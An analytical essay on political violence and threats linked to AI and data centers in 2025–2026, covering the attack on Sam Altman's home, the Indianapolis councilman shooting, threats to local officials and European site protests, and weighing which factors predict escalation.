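A warning of extinction supplies at most the first step. Many peaceful people accept some version of the second, since most of us think that police may shoot a gunman to save a crowd. The reasoning breaks down at the third step, because several companies are building similar systems and all of them can replace their staff. The fourth step, the belief that lawful channels are closed, is hard to maintain while legislatures are still debating AI laws. Campaigners who want to warn people without encouraging attacks can therefore say openly, without weakening their warning, that violence would not work and that lawful action might.

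Defenders of the warnings reply that a sincere warning is not incitement, and American law clearly supports them. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The statement "AI could kill everyone" does not advocate a crime. Moreno-Gama's alleged call for others to kill comes much closer to incitement, although a court might still question whether the killing he called for was imminent.

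But lawful speech can still contribute to violence, so the law does not settle the matter. A better reply is that a warning may be true. If a chemist reports that a factory is poisoning a river and a reader sets fire to the factory, the chemist was still right to publish. The chance of such a reaction is a reason to word the report carefully, but it would justify silence only if the expected harm from attacks exceeded the benefit of people knowing.

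Defenders also point out that the companies issue the same warnings. If speaking of extinction were incitement, Altman would have helped to incite the attack on his own home. This is a good argument against blaming only the critics, but the warnings differ in how certain they are and whom they blame. The statement Altman signed described a risk and named nobody, while the activist in San Francisco spoke of a certainty and named a company. A listener who hears that a risk exists can respond in several ways, but one who hears that a particular firm is about to commit mass murder has been given a target. Coxon's prediction falls between the two, since he was close to certain but was describing AI in general.

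The lockdown is the critics' strongest evidence among the known cases, because the activist himself cited the extinction he expected as his justification. But if he was the cofounder who disappeared, he reportedly favoured violence during a bitter personal dispute. Other members who shared his fears did not follow him.

The evidence from the Altman case is mixed. The second part of the document is about extinction, as its title indicates, but the attacker's lawyer blames psychosis. Both explanations could be true, since people with psychosis often form delusions from what they read or hear. If so, warnings about extinction may have led him to choose Altman as a target without being the reason he became violent.

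The Montreal vandalism does not fit the critics' account well. The reported slogan was about data centers, though Wilkins links the damage to fear of an AI doomsday. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning of extinction, so the institute was an odd choice for anyone acting on that fear. Its role in the conference is a simpler explanation for why it was targeted. The note left after the shooting in Indianapolis did not mention extinction either, and the anarchist cells were burning power lines and railway cables years before the companies' leaders signed their statement.

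### How many people sympathize

Polls show that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that their reasons are usually more immediate, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. These polls measure opinions about AI and are not evidence of sympathy for the attack on Altman, just as disliking the price of medicine is not evidence of support for murdering an insurance executive.

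They do help with the base rate. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a bare majority is about 135 million people. Suppose that only one in a hundred of them expects AI to cause extinction:

135 million ÷ 100 = 1.35 million believers

1.35 million ÷ 2 known cases = one case per 675,000 believers

The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess and the second case rests on allegations, but attackers would still be extremely rare with a different guess. The calculation does not rule out that the warnings had some influence, because without them there might have been no cases. If the rate stayed constant while the number of believers grew tenfold, there would be 20 cases instead of two, so even a very rare reaction could become a serious problem for the people targeted.

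A useful survey would ask directly whether the firebombing was justified, as Jolley and Paterson did about the attacks on phone masts in 2020. If attitudes to AI follow the pattern they found, many more people will excuse an attack than would take part in one.

Such passive sympathy can still matter, as it probably did when Nottinghamshire villagers kept silent about the Luddites. The response to the attack on Altman's home differed in at least one way because Stop AI, which shares the fear of extinction, publicly distanced itself from violence within four days.

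## Violence and threats over data centers, 2025 and 2026

Unlike people who fear AI in general, people who live beside a planned data center have a particular building to object to, and in a small town they may know everyone on the council that will vote on it. In the United States, some of these officials have received death threats, and someone shot at the home of one. In Europe, the most serious known incidents were at construction sites.

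### Why residents object

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities (cited in McCoy 2026, *As data center debate heats up this Kansas town*). Republican and Democratic areas object for much the same reasons, including farmland, water supplies and rising electricity costs (Weissert and Bryan 2026, *Polarized America united around one issue*).

*Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home* (Sarnoff, 2026) quotes Goldman Sachs economists who expect data centers to account for about 40 percent of the growth in US power demand over the next five years. By their figures, electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Fuel prices and the cost of replacing old power lines also affect bills, so the increase does not show how much data centers contributed. Many residents object more narrowly that households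 will pay for equipment that mainly serves someone else. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) describes a transmission line that Georgia Power plans to build, with 70 to 80 percent of the electricity going to data centers. One family may have to sell its home to make way for the line.

Data centers can also use a lot of water for cooling, but the best-known complaint about water concerns construction. Residents in Georgia said that work on a Meta data center had contaminated their drinking water. In May 2026 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez brought a jar of brown water from there to a hearing, though the jar did not prove what had caused the discoloration.

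Developers promise jobs in return, mostly in construction. In Indianapolis, supporters of one project expected about 300 construction jobs over three years. A finished data center often needs only 20 to 50 staff, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026). Building unions still tend to support the projects (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Landowners can also make a lot of money, though one Kentucky farming family turned down $26 million for part of its land.

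Secrecy adds to the anger. In Claremore, Oklahoma, city officials signed non-disclosure agreements on behalf of a project's developers, 404 Media reported. Mayor Kate Gallego of Phoenix said she often learns that a technology company has arrived by checking the utility's list of its biggest customers, according to Aruba Today's *U.S. mayors push back against data center boom as AI backlash grows*. Developers may keep quiet simply because landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. But by the time residents hear of a project, the council may be ready to vote. Emporia, Kansas, a city of 25,000, announced its data center on 2 June 2026 and voted the next day to annex 1,000 acres for it.

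### Who decides

A developer usually needs local permission to build. If the land is zoned for farming or housing, the developer asks the town or county to rezone it. If the land is outside the town, the developer may ask the town to annex it. A planning board considers the request, residents get a few minutes each to speak, and elected officials vote. A January report in Fortune (2026) describes boards trying to work out whether data centers fit their zoning rules, while some places have no zoning.

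These officials are visible to residents but often have less power than they appear to. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board refused to rezone more than 500 acres of farmland for a data center that would serve Oracle and OpenAI and draw 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. The developers sued and won a settlement that let them build, according to Planet Detroit's *Saline Township treasurer resigns over data center death threats* (2026). Developers are also suing reluctant towns in New Jersey, Scully reports in a States Newsroom bulletin. In Boulder City, Nevada, the federal government approved a data center on public land without giving residents a say, according to Hoplamazian's *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* (2026). One resident called this "tyranny" at a meeting of the city council, which had not made the decision.

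Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, uses the term "accountability gap" for harm done through AI systems when no identifiable person is responsible. A vote on a data center gives people a named official to associate with AI. He told Newsweek, in an article the Miami Herald reprinted as *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), that local officials are "far more exposed than CEOs" because their home addresses are public and they have no bodyguards.

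### The shooting in Indianapolis

The developer Metrobloks wanted to build a data center on about 13 acres in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighbourhood of Indianapolis. On 1 April 2026, Councilman Ron Gibson spoke in favour of it at a meeting of the city's Metropolitan Development Commission. The crowd booed him, and most people in the room stood to show disapproval. The commission approved the project anyway.

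At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that bullets struck a few steps from the table where the boy had played with Lego the day before. Police did not arrive until about 9 a.m. Moneywise reported that Gibson had gone back to bed without turning on the lights and found the bullet holes later that morning.

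The Newsweek article says that Gibson had voted for the project, but CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the council's vote was still to come. The attacker may therefore have wanted to intimidate the council before its vote, as well as to punish Gibson.

Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted", and the FBI helped with the investigation. Police had not identified a suspect or arrested anyone in the days afterwards. The Counter Extremism Project later described the allegations as awaiting a court's judgment, but the April reports mention no defendant. Until there is one, the note reading "No Data Centers" is the main evidence of motive. It is strong evidence because the attack came five days after the commission's vote, but it does not show whether the shooter lived nearby or had ever attended a meeting.

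Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighbourhood group that opposes the project, condemned the shooting and denied any connection with the note. Gibson continued to support the data center, and Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) described the attack as the first violence in a widespread local dispute. Organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned in April that he and other councillors could expect a fight at the next election, and campaigns against incumbents were under way by December, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

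Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to local officials as executives get better protection, which he calls a "substitution effect". This shooting does not test his idea, because it came four days before the attack on Sam Altman's home, and someone angry about a rezoning in Indianapolis had reason to choose Gibson without considering an executive.

### Threats against officials

Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that officials have received threats whichever way they voted on data centers (*Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*). The table lists five cases from 2026.

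| Place | What officials had decided | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | Refused the project, then settled the developers' lawsuit | Death threats; the treasurer resigned in May |
| Marshall, Michigan | Passed a one-year moratorium on 3 August | A death threat, of which police told them on 12 August |
| Salix, Iowa | Annexed 900 acres in April for a site Google was evaluating | Threats from May onwards; a meeting postponed in August |
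| Box Elder County, Utah | Approved a project | Police stationed outside a commissioner's house |
| Emporia, Kansas | Annexed 1,000 acres in June | Threatening messages from late July; meetings moved online |

Marshall's council had done what data center opponents usually ask for. The threat could have come from a supporter of the project, or from an opponent who thought one year was too short. Police had not identified a suspect by late August.

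The council of Salix, a town of about 300 people, was due on 12 August to discuss a moratorium. The mayor, Kevin Nelson, postponed the meeting that morning because of "death threats and terroristic threats", he told Siouxland Public Media (2026). Facebook posts had put the town's government "in the crosshairs", according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa community postpones city council meeting after threats* (2026), and the county sheriff opened an investigation. The council met eight days later with officers in the room and voted 3 to 2 against the moratorium.

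Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, resigned in tears on 13 May after six years in office. 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats* quotes her repeating one of the messages, "I'm gonna tar and feather you." Someone else had hoped that board members would die of Lyme disease. Such a wish is vicious but differs from a stated intent to kill, though the recipient cannot easily tell how serious either one is. Nobody had attacked Zink when she resigned. Officials have also left during disputes elsewhere, including the city manager of Janesville, Wisconsin, and a council member in Festus, Missouri, according to Gizmodo.

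People sometimes also call lawful political pressure a threat. In Edgecombe County, North Carolina, a Vietnam veteran named David Batts told the commissioners who had approved a data center near his home, "We will primary you", meaning that opponents would run against them for their party's nomination. He then beat one of them himself, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). In Imperial County, California, a resident held up what he said were signatures for a recall vote against the board's chair and told her, "Count your days." Given the signatures, he most likely meant her days in office, but someone reading only the words could take them for a death threat.

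Some claims of threats are hard to check. Emporia's city manager, Trey Cocking, cited credible threats when the city moved two commission meetings online in August and dropped public comment. McCoy asked for evidence under the state's open records law, and the city refused. Cocking replied that officials had received many hostile and threatening messages since 28 July, some mentioning their families, although no formal police report existed. The messages may have been frightening, but the refusal left residents unable to judge whether the city had a good reason to keep them out.

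There has been at least one prosecution. In El Centro, California, a 22-year-old man faces a felony charge for allegedly threatening a local developer in a Facebook group, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. The county did not publish what he allegedly wrote.

In December 2025, an Indiana councilwoman said her family had been "swatted", according to Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly*. Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to someone's home. It can put a family in physical danger, so it is closer to an attack on people than most threats are.

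### Arrests at public meetings

The news site Futurism counted at least 37 arrests of data center opponents in the United States in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and most of those arrested had been peaceful. In Claremore, police arrested a farmer who went over his speaking time at a council meeting in February. The city charged him with criminal trespass, which carries a $200 penalty, and he has promised to fight the charge.

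On 22 July, officers in Emporia removed Lux Claridge, a high school physics teacher, for clapping after a warning not to. The arrest came six days before the threatening messages began, according to Cocking. Anger at the arrest may have added to the messages, though the timing does not prove a link. The city dropped its own charges on 24 August and referred the case to the county attorney.

A man named Arvizu, who had spoken against the Imperial County project, says an officer made him leave after he cheered the "Count your days" remark. He was then arrested outside. ArcaMax reports that the sheriff's office sent the case to the district attorney for review.

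Gliha and Freeman covered threats and arrests together, and officials also tend to connect them. Emporia's commissioners, while meeting online because of threats, discussed limiting public comment to 30 minutes, with two minutes per speaker. Those limits would do little to stop anonymous letter-writers and would mostly affect people who come to meetings and give their names.

### Building sites in France and the Netherlands

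In November 2025 arsonists set fire to a site in Meudon, near Paris, where the American company Equinix was building a data center. Lubrano attributes the fire to an anarchist cell. Attacking an unfinished building is plainly sabotage, and this attack targeted AI more directly than the Berlin power cut two months later.

Dutch activists have mostly trespassed. In August 2025 members of Geef Tegengas ("push back"), a group that blockades ports, building sites and other infrastructure, climbed onto the roof of a Microsoft data center near Middenmeer. This was closer to civil disobedience than to sabotage. A newspaper investigation had found that Israeli military intelligence was storing large amounts of data about Palestinians on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands (Arab News, *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof*, 2025).

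In mid-July 2026 the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. The group objected to the data center's electricity use and to the power of a few very rich people. The Soufan Center lists this as a sign of escalation but mentions no injuries or arrests. Without a police account of the damage, it is hard to say whether this was sabotage or a messy protest.

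The largest action took place in Amsterdam on 6 November 2026, at the site of a data center that Microsoft will lease. Police say they stopped a group on the way and confiscated tools for getting into the site, then let the protesters continue to the designated demonstration area. Some forced their way onto the site. Police allege that people damaged property there, and they suspect that items found on some of those arrested came from the site.

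The organizers describe the protest as a blockade meant to stop work. In a statement quoted in Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray*, Geef Tegengas argued that technology companies use data centers to extend their control over people's data and to win the AI race. Riot police used batons and pepper spray. Anke Bakker, who leads the Party for the Animals on the city council, attended a supporting demonstration beside the site. She was shocked by what she heard about police conduct and planned to ask Amnesty International's observers for their view before raising it with the mayor.

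Police first estimated 150 to 200 arrests and later counted 218. Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) reports that all were free by the next afternoon, one of them after a night in a cell. The data center is filing a criminal complaint for vandalism and break-in, according to Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026).

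The 218 arrests were for trespass, not sabotage. Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) reports that police gave the occupiers a chance to leave and arrested those who stayed. About 50 supporters of Fossielvrij, a campaign against fossil fuels, stood outside the fence throughout, and onvista's *Protest gegen Microsoft-Rechenzentrum in Amsterdam* (2026) reports that they had only planned to demonstrate there.

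News outlets also disagreed about what the protest was for. *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026) called the occupiers pro-Palestinian, and protesters did chant "Free, free Palestine". Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* described a protest against powering data centers with fossil fuels. Each description probably fits part of the crowd. According to InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026), Geef Tegengas called the protest, held during a week of protests in 15 countries, Europe's first mass action against large data centers.

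### How much of the opposition is violent

Hundreds of local groups in 42 US states were opposing data centers by the end of 2025, according to figures in The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). More than 500 towns had restricted building by August 2026, and opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025 alone. Suppose that only 50 people took part in a campaign in each of those 500 towns:

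500 × 50 = 25,000 campaigners

The Indianapolis shooting would then be one attack for every 25,000 campaigners, even if the shooter was one of them. The figure of 50 is a guess, and probably low, since hundreds of people turned out in Emporia alone.

Threats are more common than attacks, but nobody has a good count of them. The Soufan Center searched X and Reddit over the year to July 2026 and found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the posts opposing data centers. Most of the direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, and only a small minority were against council members, planners or companies. The researchers thought many were rhetoric, such as a picture of a guillotine under the announcement of a new project.

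Their method may understate the danger to officials in particular. The threats in Salix and El Centro were on Facebook, and those in Emporia came by letter, email, phone and social media. Someone trying to frighten a councillor in a town of 300 has little reason to post on Reddit. The surge in posts that the Soufan Center saw from April 2026 is also ambiguous, because people were discussing the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home as well as the data centers.

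Some violence is only loosely connected with data centers. In June 2026 prosecutors charged five people with conspiracy to commit murder over an alleged plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. One suspect had joined an online group that complained about data centers using up communities' water, government corruption and the Jeffrey Epstein files. The alleged targets were a crowd and senior officials, so the case is weak evidence of the risk to data centers, and counting it as data center violence would inflate a very small total.

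Police have sometimes treated the risk as larger than their evidence supported. According to an opinion column in The Blaze, the Philadelphia bulletin that Sledge and Biddle obtained warned that extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centers, but said authorities had no specific information about planned attacks in the area.

### The claim of foreign influence

Some politicians and officials have suggested that foreign powers are behind the opposition to data centers. The Inquirer opinion column *You hate data centers* (2026) objects that the authorities are treating ordinary citizens as terrorists or dupes of China. In August 2026 the social network X issued a statement about foreign accounts stoking the opposition.

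A platform can estimate where an account is, how often it posts and how many people see the posts. Those figures could show that accounts abroad were taking part in the debate, but not that a government controlled them. People abroad have their own opinions about data centers, and Malaysians, Spaniards and Dutch people have been protesting against them in their own countries. View counts would not show that a post changed anyone's mind or that the people who saw it lived near a proposed site.

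Much of the American opposition visibly began locally. In Emporia, Jay Vehige, a lifelong resident, organized opponents and spent $1,740 of their donations on a search of the city's records. The Soufan Center traced surges of online anger to specific American stories, including the Kentucky family that refused to sell and a progressive newsroom's video about water in Georgia. It did not sort the posts by country, so foreign accounts may have helped spread them, but they would have been amplifying a complaint that residents already had.

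Comparing places would give better evidence of whether foreign accounts created the opposition. If they did, residents should object more strongly where those accounts had been most active, and the posts should predate the first local petitions. Linking the posts to violence would require evidence about individual attackers, such as which posts they had read. That evidence cannot yet be gathered for the Indianapolis shooting because the shooter has not been found.

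## What predicts escalation to violence

A useful predictor of violence has to be present where people attack a technology and mostly absent where they don't. Researchers have usually checked only the places with attacks, because attacks leave court records and newspaper reports, while places without them leave almost no evidence. People also use "predict" for two separate questions: why a wave of attacks starts in a certain place and year, and why one person attacks when thousands with the same grievance don't.

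### Eight candidates

Loss of livelihood fits the first two episodes well but the later ones poorly. Knitters, croppers, weavers and farm labourers attacked machines that took their work or lowered their pay. Kaczynski objected to technology as such, the mast arsonists feared for their health, and the one robotaxi attacker who may have been defending his income only threw eggs. People hostile to AI online constantly bring up jobs. But the FBI says the document police found on the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home is about extinction, and the note in Indianapolis was about data centers.

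Displaced workers' chances of finding other work may matter as much as the displacement. In 1830 the link between threshing machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in remote ones. Nobody has made a similar comparison for any other episode.

The best regarded of the eight predictors is closed channels, the belief that courts, elections, bargaining and petitions cannot help. The Luddites had good reason to believe this, but so did the Royton weavers, who refused to break the law. In Indianapolis, the city council had not yet voted when someone shot at Ron Gibson's house. In Marshall, Michigan, officials had already passed a moratorium when they learned of a death threat.

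An attacker can believe that nonviolent channels are closed when they are open. This belief is hard to test as a predictor of violence, because investigators learn what he believed only if he wrote it down or talks. Someone who has decided to attack also has good reason to say that nothing else would have worked.

Belief in a grave danger seems to matter, though the evidence on anger is weaker than one would expect. People who believed the 5G rumour were more likely to approve of the mast fires, but anger explained little of the link. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies of people who support, intend or commit political violence. Anger had a correlation of 0.40 with saying that one would use violence and of 0.20 with having used it (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The second figure has a margin of error from −0.06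 to 0.43, so anger may have no link to actual violence.

Recent attacks that others can copy explain the timing of violence better than any other factor on the list, though they cannot explain the first attack in a series. Contagion is well established for the Swing riots and likely for the attacks on phone masts. Attackers may also copy violence committed for a different cause, so tracking only attacks on technology can miss an influence. Lubrano reports that the man accused of attacking Altman's home drew inspiration from Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive. Months earlier, the Altman suspect had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview.

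Organizers can encourage violence or restrain it. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that they helped the Swing riots spread. But organizers also wrote the Royton handbill, and Stop AI removed a cofounder who had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Unlike a crowd, a lone actor doesn't need anyone to organize him, and he may be more dangerous because he has nobody to talk him out of violence.

In all these cases, attackers had targets they could easily reach and blame, such as village workshops, masts on open ground, stationary robotaxis or a councillor's front door. The presence of such targets probably predicts where an attack will happen better than whether one will happen.

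Policing is the hardest predictor to interpret, because policing and violence can each cause the other. Arrests in 1830 reduced rioting in the same parish the following week, and prosecutions seem to have helped end the Earth Liberation Front. Harsh treatment of protesters may instead increase violence. At Creys-Malville in France in 1977, police killed one person at a protest against a nuclear power station and injured more than 100. The sociologist Dieter Rucht, who compared anti-nuclear movements in several countries, found that governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed their opponents made them more radical.

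*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reports that Donatella della Porta reached a similar conclusion about clandestine groups in Italy, Germany and the Basque Country. She found that violence spread when people thought the state had overreacted to protest. These findings are consistent if arresting people for crimes discourages them, while beating a mostly peaceful crowd draws new people into violence. But governments may also have been harshest where movements were already most violent, which comparisons of a few countries cannot rule out.

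The evidence that too little policing predicts escalation is even weaker. Nobody stopped the crowd that burned a Waymo in Chinatown, but parked cars are unguarded on most nights, so the lack of police does little to explain that attack.

In the table, "measured" means that researchers compared places or people and found a link. "Inferred" means that documents, statements or timing suggest a link, and "absent" means that the evidence points against one.

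| Episode | Lost livelihood | Little other work | Closed channels | Grave danger and anger | Attacks to copy | Local organizers | Easily reached target | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Absent | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Swing riots | Measured | Measured | Inferred | Absent | Measured | Measured | Inferred | Measured |
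| Kaczynski and later cells | Absent | Absent | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Absent | Inferred | Unknown |
| Phone masts | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Measured | Inferred | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown |
| Robotaxis | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Inferred | Unknown |
| AI companies | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown |
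| Data centers | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown |

Five of the six "measured" entries are for the Swing riots, which historians can study across nearly 10,000 parishes. The sixth, on phone masts, measures approval of the fires, not participation in them. The target column is full, but that doesn't show that easy access to a target predicts violence, because masts and councillors' houses were just as easy to reach in places where nobody attacked them.

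### Veilleux-Lepage's account of AI

In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage combined several of these predictors into an argument about AI, which The Soufan Center summarized in May. He asks how AI affects the conditions in which political violence begins, while most researchers who study AI and terrorism ask how terrorists might use AI or how the police might use it against them.

His starting point is grievance, which he sorts into three domains:

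- **The economic order.** AI may take people's jobs and concentrate wealth in a few companies, and data centers leave their neighbours with the costs in electricity and water.
- **State and institutional power.** Governments may fail to regulate AI, or may use it for surveillance, policing and war. He puts the fear of extinction here too, but treats it separately because the harm lies in the future.
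- **The social and personal fabric.** AI may isolate people or damage their sense of who they are, and it may injure someone directly. His example is a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with a companion chatbot.

AI can create a grievance in any of these domains, worsen an old one, or give scattered complaints a single focus. In his view, how people experience the harm matters more than how severe it is.

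AI systems often create an accountability gap by spreading a decision along a chain of people who each do a small part of it. Suppose an algorithm refuses someone's claim for benefits. Its designers made their choices months earlier and had never heard of the claimant, the official who passes on the refusal didn't make it, and no executive asked for it. The claimant has been harmed but cannot find anyone who made the decision. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people then look for someone or something they can identify, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a substation, or the councillor who approved a data center.

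The rapid spread of a technology raises the risk of violence only indirectly, by outpacing the institutions that could help the people it harms. Regulators, courts, unions and retraining schemes take years to respond to a new technology. They had decades to respond to household electrification in the United States, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022. People harmed in the meantime find no remedy and may conclude that none is coming.

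The accountability gap describes some grievances better than it describes the attacks so far. Gibson, Altman and the hosier who cut a knitter's pay in 1811 were all identifiable people who had made identifiable decisions. The gap also isn't new if Binfield is right that war and bad harvests drove the Luddites, since they too responded to distant troubles by attacking something close at hand.

Veilleux-Lepage calls the framework theoretical and says he has not tested it on a representative set of cases and cannot predict when violence will occur. His examples come mainly from North America, Britain and western Europe. He thinks many of the grievances are well founded, and warns that treating critics of AI as extremists would confirm their belief that nobody will listen.

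He also says that these grievances are necessary but not sufficient for the violence, which is his answer to the objection that hundreds of millions of people share them and only a handful have attacked anyone. The answer is fair, but with it the framework loses most of its predictive value, because grievances that common do little to identify the few people who will attack.

The categories can also be stretched to include a pay dispute, so few cases are likely to contradict the framework. Veilleux-Lepage discusses an April 2026 fire at a warehouse in Ontario, California, that caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a worker started it while filming himself complaining about his wages. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that the man did not mention AI, but treats the case as a template for what a worker displaced by automation might do.

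### Technologies that arrived quietly

Grievances, closed channels for complaint and visible targets appear in the cases of the Luddites, Kaczynski and the mast fires, but these cases were chosen because they were violent. Testing whether those features predict violence requires checking whether they were missing when a technology arrived without sabotage.

Household electricity, washing machines, personal computers and cash machines all spread widely without a known wave of attacks, but most of them put few people out of work at once. Shipping containers are a better test. From the 1960s they eliminated most of the work of loading ships, in port districts where dockers often had few other job options, and the cranes were easy to see. Dockers responded mostly with strikes and bargaining. On the West Coast of the United States, their union agreed in 1960 to accept new machinery in return for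 guaranteed earnings and better retirement terms. The dockers had a strong union, while the knitters of 1811 could not legally form one. This contrast supports the idea that violence is more likely when workers lack legal channels for their grievances, but it is only one pair of cases, chosen with the outcomes already known.

Places that stayed quiet during a violent episode make a fairer comparison. Nearly three quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. By June 2026, no attacks like those in San Francisco had been reported on Waymo's cars in Austin or Atlanta.

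The sociologist Doug McAdam and his colleague Hilary Boudet designed a study to avoid this problem. Between 2006 and 2011 they examined 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects that federal regulators considered an environmental risk. They chose the communities regardless of whether anyone had protested, so they could study how often opposition arose as well as what form it took.

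Researchers could do the same for data centers by listing every proposal in a given year, recording the eight predictors for each, and counting petitions, lawsuits, threats and attacks. Attacks would be too rare for statistical analysis, with one shooting at an official's home in the United States. Threats might be common enough if officials reported them consistently.

### Which person attacks

Conditions in a place do little to predict which individuals will turn violent, because everyone there shares them. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study terrorism, describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and those who justify violence for it, to a few who feel personally obliged to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists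 and people who break the law, to those who attack civilians. A person can skip levels, and can be high on one pyramid and low on the other.

McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. They compare this with suicide, noting that in one survey about 45 percent of American college students had thought about it and 5 percent had attempted it. Some people also act without radical ideas, because a friend asks them to or they want status or excitement. Several of the people who wrecked robotaxis while onlookers applauded may belong in that group.

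The review by Wolfowicz and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on what researchers measure. These are their pooled correlations, with a dash where they had too few data:

| Factor | Approving of political violence | Saying one would use it | Having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in prison | – | – | 0.63 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | 0.37 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
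| Delinquent or radical friends | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 (uncertain) |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 (uncertain) | 0.19 |

People who use political violence are much like other violent criminals. Michael Whitty, who had 29 previous convictions when he burned a mast near Liverpool, fits that description, but Christine Grayson, a charity fundraiser, doesn't. Recently losing a job is more strongly linked to violence than being unemployed, perhaps because the shock matters more than the poverty. This doesn't show that losing a job to a machine leads people to attack machines, since someone who has just been dismissed might attack over any cause.

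The right-hand column warrants caution. Only 12 studies compared terrorists with other people, the figures for prison and job loss each rest on two estimates, and none of the ideologies the researchers examined was hostile to technology. Almost all the studies collected data at a single point in time, so they cannot show what came first.

*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 10,407 people in 40 countries that tested the 12 strongest factors from the earlier review against each other. Three remained clearly linked to willingness to use violence: finding moral justifications for it, an obsessive commitment to a cause, and believing that one's group suffers discrimination. Knowing which cause people supported added little to the prediction. Willingness rose sharply only among people with strong justifications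 for violence, which suggests that a mild "I can see why he did it" is a much weaker warning sign than a firm belief that the victims deserve it.

Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain. The first two factors still stood out in this group, but discrimination mattered less. Like the mast survey, this survey measured what people said they would do. Even the prisoners described their present intentions rather than past crimes.

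McCauley and Moskalenko describe two types of lone actor. The "disconnected-disordered" type has a grievance, few friends, some experience with weapons and often a mental illness, and Kaczynski is their example. The "caring-compelled" type is socially normal and feels other people's suffering so strongly that he thinks he must act. The man accused in San Francisco could be either type, since his lawyer describes psychosis and the document he was allegedly carrying describes a duty to save humanity. If one defendant can fit both types, the types are not much use for identifying future attackers.

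Taking part in political protest is a poor predictor of violence. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a comparison of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals in Europe and Canada. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, to have had a job and to have studied at university. The groups are small, but the result gives police forces reason to doubt the value of collecting the names of people who speak at council meetings.

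### Nine attackers among 100,000 suspects

Suppose that 100 million American adults worry about AI. That is a cautious figure, since ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports majorities for both views in an October poll. Suppose also that 10 of these people will attack someone or something, and that somebody invents a test that identifies 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

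10 attackers × 90% = 9 correctly flagged

99,999,990 others × 0.1% ≈ 100,000 wrongly flagged

A flagged person would have about a one in 11,000 chance of being an attacker. The police would have to investigate 100,000 harmless people to find nine attackers, and would still miss the tenth. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 11 million harmless people, and no psychological test is nearly that accurate.

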